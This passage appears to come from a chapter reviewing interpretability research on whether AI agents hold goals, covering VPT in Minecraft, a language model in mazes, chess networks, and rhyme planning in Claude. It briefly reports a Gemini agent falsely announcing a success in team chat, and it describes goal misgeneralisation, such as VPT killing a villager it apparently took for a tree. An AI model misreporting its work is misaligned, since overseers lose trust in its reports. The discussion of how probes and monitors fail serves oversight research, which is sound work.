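They also ran a test similar to the courier test, giving VPT enough logs for a crafting table at the start of a game. The first time, VPT picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees. It took over 500 more games for that to happen again, and in most of the others VPT went on to craft. The test doesn't distinguish between an agent that wanted logs only as a means to tools and a network that had learned that players with logs in their inventory usually start crafting, because both would go on to craft.

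Imitation can produce subgoals that are easier to read than VPT's. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained small networks to predict the moves of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. The data did not label where an agent was heading, but a linear probe could read the current subgoal from the network's activations, with growing confidence as the agent's path made the subgoal clearer. The researchers then trained a small add-on for each subgoal that altered the activations halfway through the network. When they switched on the add-ons in the right order, the network completed routes that were longer than any in its training data and visited the subgoals in new orders.

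That is good evidence that a cloned network can act on a subgoal, although the add-ons contribute learned information of their own. The probe read an estimate of what someone else was trying to reach, which the network inferred from the moves so far, much as VPT has to infer its task from recent evidence. The network could have produced this result without having a subgoal fixed beforehand.

Newer Minecraft agents keep their plans outside the network. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that four copies of a general-purpose Google DeepMind model finished the game in 27 hours and 14 minutes by writing 2,783 short programs. Their instructions were to save work in progress and next steps in written notes, because the system condenses an agent's working text when it grows too long. People can read such notes, but what an agent writes can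 be wrong. One agent's program falsely announced a success in the team's chat, and the agent retracted the claim two minutes later.

### A villager under the leaves

Image-recognition networks often identify an object partly by its surroundings, so Jucys and colleagues looked for surroundings that would mislead VPT. In ordinary villages, it sometimes attacked villagers who were standing under trees, but they ran away and it stopped attacking. The researchers then used invisible blocks to hold a villager in brown clothes in place and put leaves and logs overhead, so that the villager stood where the trunk would be. VPT attacked this "villager-tree" most of the time. In roughly 30% of games, it punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 blows.

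VPT's behavior around the attack supports the idea that it was treating the villager as a tree trunk. In one recording, it punched for about three seconds and then looked up to chop the logs above, as it does with a real tree. In another, it opened its inventory after the attack, as it normally does after chopping, and the inventory was empty. Maps of the pixels that most affected its output suggested that from a distance it relied more on foliage than on trunks, though such maps are known to be unreliable. The study reports no comparison with a villager held still in the open, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the leaves and how much from the villager being unable to run away.

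The cause may well be the same as with the car that braked for its dashboard light. In the videos and in VPT's own practice games, the object under leaves was nearly always a tree trunk. Reinforcement learning could have corrected the error only if villagers had often stood still under trees during practice. Even then it might not have, because VPT lost no points for hitting a villager.

Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires that the bad behaviour be attributable to a goal, and describes agents that collect apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained only in short episodes kept collecting shields in long ones and collected fewer apples. Those agents identified shields correctly but gave them too much weight, whereas VPT seems to have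 misidentified the object. If VPT has the goal of getting wood, that goal already explains the attack, so we need not suppose it has acquired another.

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, VPT did not intend to kill the villager, just as Louis did not intend to run over his uncle. Monitoring for harm by detecting intentions to kill would therefore miss the attack, even if the detector were perfect. It would be more useful to detect what VPT takes the object in front of it to be.

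A much cruder safeguard worked in a preliminary trial. In front of a real tree, VPT's probability of attacking is often above 99.99%, so the researchers blocked any attack with a probability below 99%. VPT then left the villager alone but still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe. Its output evidently still differed somewhat between a villager and a trunk. The same rule later left it stuck trying to dig down through grass.

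### A language model in a maze

Nobody tells VPT what to do, so its behaviour is the only evidence of its goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent with an explicit instruction. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text maze that marked the model's position, the goal and every wall, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At each step, the model wrote some reasoning and then chose up, down, left or right.

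A standard search program can compute the shortest routes through such a maze, so the researchers could mark each move as optimal or not. They used 300 mazes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to dense mazes, with ten runs on each. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in mazes with no inner walls to 66.6% in the densest. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

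These results fit an agent trying to reach the goal with limited skill, but they would also fit a model that had learned some good rules for moving towards a marked square. A low score can't show that the goal is missing either, because someone who badly wants to leave a maze may still get lost. Arghal and colleagues therefore looked inside the model for its picture of the maze and its plans.

Their probe for the map took the activations at the end of the prompt and the coordinates of one square, and predicted what was in that square. Repeating this for every square gave a decoded map. A probe with a hidden layer got around 70% of squares right. In one setting it got 75.7%, while a plain weighted sum got only 39.1%. The decoded maps were blurry, in that they nearly always marked the goal's true position but also marked neighbouring squares, and they were poor on walls. The probe's single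 best guess for the position of the goal or the agent was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest mazes.

The researchers then checked whether the model's mistakes would have made sense in the decoded maze. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the decoded one. They conclude that a substantial share of the errors came from a faulty picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

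That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. With only four possible moves, a wrong move will often happen to be right in a slightly different maze, and the paper doesn't estimate how often. If the decoded map were the model's own picture of the maze, it should explain the model's moves better than the true maze does, but overall it explains them slightly worse. In the 7 × 7 mazes, for example, 90.1% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 97.3% on the true one. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to reducing a blurry map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the match rose above the figure for the true maze, but more candidates also mean that more moves count as correct.

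### Before and after the reasoning

The researchers used another probe to look for plans. It predicted the model's next ten moves simultaneously, so that it could not use its guess about one move to predict the next. They ran it on activations from just before and just after the model's written reasoning.

| What the probe recovers | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% | 60% |
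| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Activations from after the reasoning gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves. For longer sequences, activations from before the reasoning did better, predicting all five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases and all seven in 3.8%. Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the maze towards choosing its next move.

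However, a probe could beat random guessing just by learning common sequences of moves, since sensible routes often repeat the same move several times. A better comparison would be with a predictor of similar size that saw the maze but not the activations. The paper does provide some evidence that the probe wasn't solving the maze itself, because a larger version of the probe did not consistently do better.

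The probe does better after the reasoning because by then the model has usually chosen a move in its written text, and the researchers note that its probability for that move is close to 1. An overseer who read the reasoning could probably predict the move more reliably than the probe did. The activations from before the reasoning are more interesting for oversight because no written choice exists yet, but the probe predicted the next move correctly from them less than half the time.

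### The key with no door

The researchers next added keys. In one set of 100 runs, the model needed a key to get through a locked door. It always fetched the key and reached the goal. In another set, they removed the door, which made the key useless. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% were towards the key.

The 75% is a share of only the moves that weren't optimal. In those mazes, 97.2% of moves were optimal on average, so moves that strayed towards the key made up only about 2% of the total. Some of them would have gone that way by chance, since about half of the possible directions in an open maze bring the agent closer to any given object.

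In a further test, the model could take either of two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. It collected the key in 67.3% of runs, while an agent indifferent to the key would do so in about half. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with a key and 75.5% of matched runs without one. With about 100 runs of each kind, the four-point gap could easily be chance, so the evidence that the key affected the model's route is stronger than the evidence that it made the model reach the goal less often.

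Agents in earlier work showed a stronger attachment to keys. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why the proportions matter. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests, but with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours to collect every key it can reach.

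GPT-OSS-20B behaved differently. It ignored the key in 83% of runs when the key was out of its way, and took it about two-thirds of the time when the key lay on an equally good route. This looks more like an association that influences close decisions than a goal the model will make sacrifices for. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the association comes from training data, since keys usually mean progress in games.

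The prompt, rather than the training data, could explain the model's drift towards keys. It said that keys can unlock doors and, under the heading "Important", that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door. The model may have taken this as a hint about what mattered. Removing those lines would test this. The prompt also states whether the agent is already carrying a key, which would allow a version of the courier test. Telling the model that it already has a key should remove the attraction if it wants to have one, but not if it is reacting to the symbol on the map.

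### The four questions

The closest thing to a readable intention in VPT is a pattern in one attention head. It appears when VPT has finished one subtask and needs the crafting table, continues while VPT gets out the table and places it, and stops once the menu is open. An intention to open the menu should behave this way. But Jucys and colleagues found the pattern by eye, and they do not report how often it appears without the menu opening afterwards. Probes on GPT-OSS-20B can read the approximate position of the goal and some information about the next few moves. The position is already in the prompt, so reading it gives an overseer nothing new.

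Steering shows that some of VPT's activations drive its behaviour. The researchers took the difference between its activations in front of a tree and in an empty field, and added three times that difference to its activations while it played. VPT kept punching the air. When they subtracted the difference instead, VPT did not punch a tree right in front of it. The activations seem to have carried something like "there is a tree here, so attack" rather than "get wood", which should have sent VPT to find a tree. The steering also left VPT unable to do things it could do before, so some of the change may have been damage.

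For GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence that the readable states drive behaviour is weak. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of mazes in which moving the agent or the goal changed the correct move, then copied activations from the model's run on one maze into its run on the other. Copying at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying at every layer always did, but that is close to replacing the maze itself or the finished answer, and would work whether or not the model had anything like a goal. The information that the probes read may be spread over many layers, or it may be a by-product the model doesn't use.

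Neither agent has shown that it holds an intention for long. VPT can work out its task again from a few seconds of play, and it applies its tree-chopping habit to a villager. GPT-OSS-20B gets a fresh prompt with the current maze before every move, so it can reach the goal without keeping a plan between moves. When the researchers hid parts of the maze, so that the model had to remember where it had been, it backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends, even with a record of its earlier moves in the prompt. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger OpenAI model, had the same trouble. The Gemini agents, which had written notes, did far better over 27 hours in Minecraft.

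Finding no sign of a goal inside either agent would not show that it lacks one. Jucys and colleagues replayed a recording of an attack on the villager and switched off 8,192 attention outputs one at a time. Whenever VPT was almost certain to attack, switching off any single output made no difference, even though the network as a whole was producing the attack. An overseer who switched off a suspected part and saw no change could wrongly conclude that it played no role. With GPT-OSS-20B, someone who tried only the simple probe would have concluded that most of the map was missing, but the larger probe found much more of it in the same activations. The map probe also had no category for keys, so it could have placed the goal correctly on the map at every move without showing that the model was walking towards the key.

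## Chess networks trained to copy moves

A network's goal is easier to identify in chess than in VPT's case, where it is hard to be certain whether the model was pursuing wood or anything brown under leaves. The rules of chess define winning, researchers know whose moves a network learned to copy, and many positions have only one winning line. If a probe predicts that a network will play a particular rook move on its next turn, anyone can check whether that move wins and whether the network plays it.

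Some chess networks learn to copy people. The Maia networks, for instance, predict what a human of a given strength would play, including mistakes. Others copy an engine, a program that finds moves by working through possible continuations. One network learned to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading engine, and reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games without working through continuations itself.

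Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, copies its own search. Its network gives every legal move a probability, and the search uses these probabilities to decide which lines to explore. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how training then adjusts the network to match the way the search divided its visits:

L = −Σ (N(a)/N) log π(a|s)

N(a) is the number of visits to move a, and N is the total number of visits. This is the same cloning loss as before, except that the network copies a search instead of a human driver.

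An engine's search concentrates its visits on moves that seem to win, so a network trained to copy it does better if it can work out what will happen later in the game. People also try to win, but they have habits and they blunder, and a network trained to copy them is penalised for leaving the blunders out. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared Maia, which copies people, with Leela, which copies search, and found that Maia favoured captures and checks, as people do. *Chessformer* (2026) uses the same architecture for both tasks, training it on either human moves or an engine's visit counts.

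### The rook move after next

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network with the search switched off. They wanted positions that a player could hardly solve without looking ahead, so they started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning line. They kept only puzzles in which the full network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at least 50% and a much smaller Leela network gave each of them at most 10%. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

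In one position, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The rook move is the third in the sequence, counting both players' moves.

Leela's network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares at each of its 15 layers. For every puzzle, the researchers made a second board with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoiled the winning move in Leela's evaluation but barely changed the small network's output. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered board.

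In the knight puzzle, the two boards differed only on h6, so as expected, swapping the activations for that square mattered most in the early layers. In the middle layers the most important square was h4, where the rook would not arrive until White's next turn. In the late layers it was g6, the square Leela was about to move to.

The same pattern held across the puzzles. On average, swapping the layer 10 activations on the third move's destination square lowered the correct move's log odds by enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. The most influential of the 61 unrelated squares had less than a third of that effect.

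One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the third move's destination to the first move's (h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle). The head has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting only the weight linking those two destinations to zero reduced the correct move's probability by an amount at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

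Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between, such as a "rook head" for rook moves. These heads seem to compute what a piece would do after it reaches a square. In puzzles with longer winning lines, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's destination. In 60% of cases, the correct move lost at least as much probability as in the previous experiment. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

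A simple probe on Leela's network, given the first move's destination, predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The test used forcing puzzles that Leela had already solved, and accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary positions.

### Calculation or pattern recognition

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that Leela may only have learned patterns that span several moves. An experienced player, for example, can recognise a knight sacrifice followed by a rook mate without calculating. The reply reports a test of Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems, which differ from positions in real games and have one winning move each. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half. But it solved deeper mates more often than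 shallow ones. On the mates it solved, it estimated White's winning chances at only about 40% on average, regardless of the mate's length, whereas a player who had seen the mate would be nearly certain of winning.

Jenner replied that these problems were probably too hard, so Leela often found the first move because it looked natural. Jenner also agreed that most of the network's parameters probably store patterns. A learned pattern involving h4 and a calculation that passes through h4 would both make the activations on h4 important, and the swapping experiment can't distinguish between them.

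A network that calculates should handle unfamiliar positions better than one that relies on learned patterns. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a different network and tested it on positions unlike those in its training data. The network followed the rules and found good moves in unusual puzzles. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, it adapted its strategy somewhat but was weaker than programs that search explicitly.

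*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the Leela experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The network carried information about both, though the seventh was close to the limit. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two promising lines. Disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made Leela switch to the other. This suggests that Leela represents both lines at once, although two competing patterns could produce the same switch.

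Williams described this weak commitment in language models, where several candidate rhymes can be active together. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found more of it in a newer Leela network. They broke the network's computation into sparse features and compared the 100 features that most affected each of its top two moves. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, so the network computed the two moves largely in parallel.

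### Moves that Leela finds and doesn't play

Jenner and colleagues looked only at puzzles that Leela solved, so their results couldn't show how often it represents a winning line and then plays something else. Sandmann and colleagues looked for those cases by feeding the activations from each layer through the network's final output stage, which shows the move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer and then dropped. Using the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles.

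Leela's look-ahead mechanism still worked on the forgotten puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and cutting the same weight in layer 12 still made the correct move less likely. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that its last layers shift towards safe moves. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering solved 519 that the network had previously missed, but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved.

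When Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search Leela had copied, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so it was not too cautious on these puzzles. Leela had learned the search's usual preference for cautious moves and applied it in positions where the search would choose a bold one.

Lin and colleagues traced a similar lapse in a position where White's queen could checkmate in one move. Leela gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. Removing a white pawn that was irrelevant to the mate raised the figure to 91.7%, and switching off a single feature that detected the pawn had nearly the same effect. They conclude that the network was giving too much weight to defensive considerations. The evidence comes from one position, though the intervention was unusually precise.

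In a forgotten puzzle, an overseer who found the winning line in the middle layers would wrongly expect the network to play it. That middle-layer state looks more like a belief that the sacrifice wins than an intention to play it.

### Playing like somebody else

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on 16 million human games written as text. The models learned only to predict the next character and never saw a board or a list of rules. A probe on the larger model identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a probe on a network with random weights. Karvonen then erased a piece from the model's activations without changing the text. This raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on the board with the piece missing from 41% to 92%.

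Knowing how good the players are also helps predict their moves, because weak and strong players choose differently. A probe distinguished weaker players, rated below 1550, from stronger ones, rated above 2050, with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for a random network. Karvonen tested whether the model used this estimate by steering it towards stronger or weaker play against Stockfish at its lowest level. The steering used the average difference in activations between 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. Karvonen also started some games with 20 random moves.

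| Win rate of the larger model | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

A player who wants to win will try to win from a messy position too. Karvonen thinks the drop to 16.7% happened because the random moves look like beginners' play, so the model keeps predicting beginners' moves. The skill probe classed 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Adding skill restored much of the lost strength, so the model evidently could have played these positions better than it did. The added activations may also carry other differences between strong and weak games, but the results are much more consistent with a model that estimates how this player would move than with one that has a fixed goal of winning.

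The model may still represent winning, because predicting a strong player's moves requires some information about what wins games. Winning would then be part of its representation of the player, as a writer's aims may be part of a language model's representation of a text.

Strong play doesn't show that an imitator has a goal of its own. *Transcendence* (2024) tested whether networks trained on games by players below a rating cap could outplay those players. Suppose that in each position, six of ten players find the best move and the other four each make a different mistake. A network that copies them perfectly gives the best move a probability of 0.6. If it always plays its most probable move, it never errs, and it beats all ten players just by following their most popular choice.

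Maia-2 takes the player's rating as an input, so researchers can run a cleaner test by changing the rating while keeping the board the same. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. They trained probes to detect 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece is under threat, and the probes were about 96% accurate at every rating. Maia-2 therefore still encodes threats when it imitates a beginner, but it chooses moves that don't account for them.

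Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into moves, separately for each of 71 of these concepts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Versions trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0%, so the activations at low ratings already contained the information needed for the best move. But each retrained layer was good only at its own concept and generally did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts, so these results don't mean that Maia-2 had chosen the best move and held it back.

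Leela and Maia-2 can therefore both contain the information needed for a better move than the one they play, but for opposite reasons. When Leela drops the winning move in a puzzle, it loses a move that its training would have rewarded. Maia-2 blunders because its training rewarded it for predicting the moves of players at a given strength, who would probably have made the same mistake. The goal of winning explains Leela's choices fairly well even when it fails, but explaining Maia-2's choices requires knowing what strength of player it is imitating.

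### What an overseer could read

Researchers could have found most of the future moves they read from Leela without looking inside it. Stockfish can find the best line from the board more reliably than the probe, which was 92% accurate. Reading future moves from Leela would be more useful when it is heading for a different line, but Jenner and colleagues point out that nobody then knows which of the many wrong lines to look for. In a post presenting the paper, Jenner judged the results "only mildly useful for AI safety". The skill estimate in Karvonen's model is a better example of something an overseer might want, since the text of a game doesn't state it.

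Both kinds of state affect which moves the network plays, and the chess evidence for this is stronger than any from VPT or the maze model. Changing one weight, or one direction in the activations, changes play in the predicted way. But the forgotten puzzles show that a state can favour one move while the network plays another.

None of these networks has shown an intention that lasts from one move to the next. Like the maze model, the version of Leela in Jenner's experiments receives only the current board, so after the knight sacrifice it has to find the rook move from scratch. Karvonen's model receives the whole game as text, but it can recompute its estimate of the players' skill from that text at every move.

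Monitoring a network through a probe or an attention head may also stop working when conditions change. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) switched off each attention head of Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2, at ratings from 700 to 2500. As the rating rose, the computation behind a move shifted to deeper layers. For knight moves that attack king and queen together, the average shift was 0.88 of a layer in a network with only eight layers. The network itself was the same throughout, and only the rating it was asked to imitate changed.

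Finding no sign of look-ahead in a chess network wouldn't show that it isn't looking ahead. Cruz found that the attention head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. In three-move puzzles where the opponent replies on another square, no single head had a strong effect, so someone watching only that head would miss whatever look-ahead there was. Leela also spreads similar information over several layers. In the checkmate that Lin and colleagues studied, the queen needed a bishop's support. Cutting the links that carried this information in three features lowered the mating move's probability only from 28.8% to 23.4%, but suppressing the same features more strongly lowered it to 0.7%.

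## A language model that picks its rhyme in advance

The chess networks compute their next move afresh for each board position. A language model can also use its attention heads to retrieve activations it computed for earlier words, so a plan formed at one point in a text could guide words much later. Rhyming couplets are a convenient place to look for such plans, because the second line has to end on a word that rhymes and makes sense. A writer can pick that word first and build the line towards it, or start writing and look for a rhyme at the end.

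### Rabbit and habit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing its most probable token at every step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, the researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing word by word without much forethought.

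To find out where "rabbit" came from, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and uses 30 million features to imitate part of the network's computation. This let them start from the output "rabbit", find the features that contributed to it, then find the features that contributed to those, and so on back to the prompt. The resulting map, called an attribution graph, describes the transcoder's imitation of Claude rather than Claude itself, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the features in Claude.

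The graph traced the last word back to the line break after "grab it", before Claude had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features then contributed to the choice of the last word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude tended to end on "habit" instead, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed too. A second graph, for the word "like", showed that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which a line ending in "habit" doesn't need.

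The researchers also suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and it changed the ending only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line makes sense but no longer rhymes, so the injected ending overrode the goal of rhyming. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

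Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Claude may not have planned its rhymes. They also chose their published examples from cases where the method had worked, and they estimate that attribution graphs give them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

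### Rewriting the plan in Claude Opus 4.6

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) returns to the same couplet with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It uses a natural language autoencoder (NLA), in which one language model turns an activation into text and another turns the text back into an activation. The NLA's description of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and gave "habit" as another possible ending. It also included an unrelated sentence about painting in a white jacket.

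The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from the original text and another from the edited text, and subtracted one from the other to get a direction, Δ. They then steered Opus at the line break:

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here h is the model's own activation, the double bars mean length, and α sets the size of the push, so at α = 0.5 the push is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. One steered line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

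The paper reports that the steering worked roughly 50% of the time. Even at steering strengths that eliminated "rabbit", fewer than 80% of lines ended in "mouse" or "house", because some were partly incoherent. One continuation was "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and another added a note in brackets about its humorous intent.

A push that large might have displaced "rabbit" whatever its direction. The replacements are better evidence, because they were the words the researchers had written into the description, so the description must have captured something that affects what Opus writes. But an overseer who tried to cancel a plan by editing its description would have failed about half the time. A description can be right about the planned word and still leave out much of what the model uses to write the line.

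Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the failures: the plan may have its main effect at a different layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the NLA may have rebuilt the activation badly. A further test makes the choice of layer a likely cause. They replaced the whole activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus, but on Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA worked at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan. The lower success rate on Opus, which comes from one couplet and a different method, is therefore not evidence that Opus plans less than Haiku.

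### A task that moves between prompts

Williams's other candidate for an intention-like state is the function vector. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he introduces it by asking what comes next in the sequence rich, poor; young, old; big, small; up. The interviewer answers "down", and language models can do the same without being told that the task is to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the internal state that carries the task.

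They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), many prompts of this kind and averaged the output of each attention head at the last token. They then scrambled the examples so that the pairs no longer had anything in common, and put the averages back one head at a time. The effect of a head is

P(correct answer with the average put back) − P(correct answer without it)

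Ten of GPT-J's 448 attention heads had the largest effects across tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on it. If researchers add the vector for opposites while the model processes the single word "common", the model tends to produce "rare".

Todd and colleagues measured the effect on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French. They used only words that each model had handled correctly when given ten proper examples.

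| Average accuracy | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, scrambled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, scrambled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector for opposites also works in ordinary sentences. When a prompt ended with the words "can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J completed it with an opposite 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% of the time with it.

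A function vector holds more than a list of likely answers. Todd and colleagues built an imitation of the opposites vector that matched the 100 words it most strongly promoted, but the imitation got only 4.8% of opposites right, compared with 48.2% for the real one. Some vectors can also be added and subtracted to make new ones. The vector for "capital of the first country in a list", plus "copy the last item", minus "copy the first item", made GPT-J name the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it was given ten worked examples of that task. The same arithmetic worked only 6% of the time for translating the last word into French.

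Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Certain features are active just before the model gives a word's opposite. When the researchers replaced them with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave synonyms in English, French and Chinese, though the replacement features had to be set to about four times their normal strength.

### Reach, commitment and planning

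*Chatting with Bots* (2024) suggests that function vectors direct behaviour the way an intention does, and the experiments support this if "function" is taken in Williams's thin sense. The vector for opposites is also abstract, since it does not specify which word to produce.

Function vectors have less reach. They mostly affect the next answer, whereas "rabbit" was active a line before Claude wrote the word. In the tests with ordinary sentences, Todd and colleagues added the vector again at every new token, so we can't tell from those tests whether the state would last if the vector were added only once.

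The planned rhyme is also a better candidate than a function vector for a role in further planning, because it helps produce the word "like". A function vector triggers computation in later layers, but that computation carries out the task without choosing means to a more distant end.

Neither the planned rhyme nor the function vector shows much commitment. When researchers suppress "rabbit", the model can switch to "habit". Function vectors can override contrary examples in scrambled prompts, but only because researchers held the vectors at a chosen strength. To show commitment, the model itself would have to resist reconsideration.

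### Planning in smaller open models

Outsiders can't look inside Anthropic's models, so several groups have looked for planning in open ones. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. The model's representation of a future word must cause it to produce that word (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that fit that word (backward planning). Being able to predict a later word from the activations isn't enough, because a model that only recites 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable without planning anything.

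Hanna and Ameisen's easiest test needs a plan only one word long. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because the next word is "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five reliably wrote "a" where it was right, but only the largest reliably wrote "an", and the two smallest never did. In the largest model, features for words like "accountant" were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often got "an" wrong, but boosting the same kind of features to five times their normal strength greatly improved the models' answers.

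Couplets were harder, and the largest Qwen-3 model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. But the middle of the new line led no better to the new rhyme than the middle of the old line did. The models usually wrote most of the line before looking back for the rhyme. Sometimes a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active in the largest model a few words early, in time for it to write "in the night".

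Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found planning more widely, in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. They steered each model at a single token, using 1.5 times the average difference between its activations for two rhymes. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering. Google's Gemma2 9B, for instance, replaced "Soaring above where true joy will sing" with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

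A model that improvises also needs to know what the first line sounded like, so a changed rhyme doesn't show that the model planned ahead. Maar and colleagues therefore deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words of the second line had made that rhyme more likely. The results were about the same for lines from steered runs as for ordinary lines.

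The disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen probably comes partly from differences between the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight bias toward a rhyme in the remaining words could show up. Hanna and Ameisen kept that line, and its rhyme could have masked a slight bias. Both groups found larger effects in larger models, which suggests that small models prepare their rhymes a little and larger ones more.

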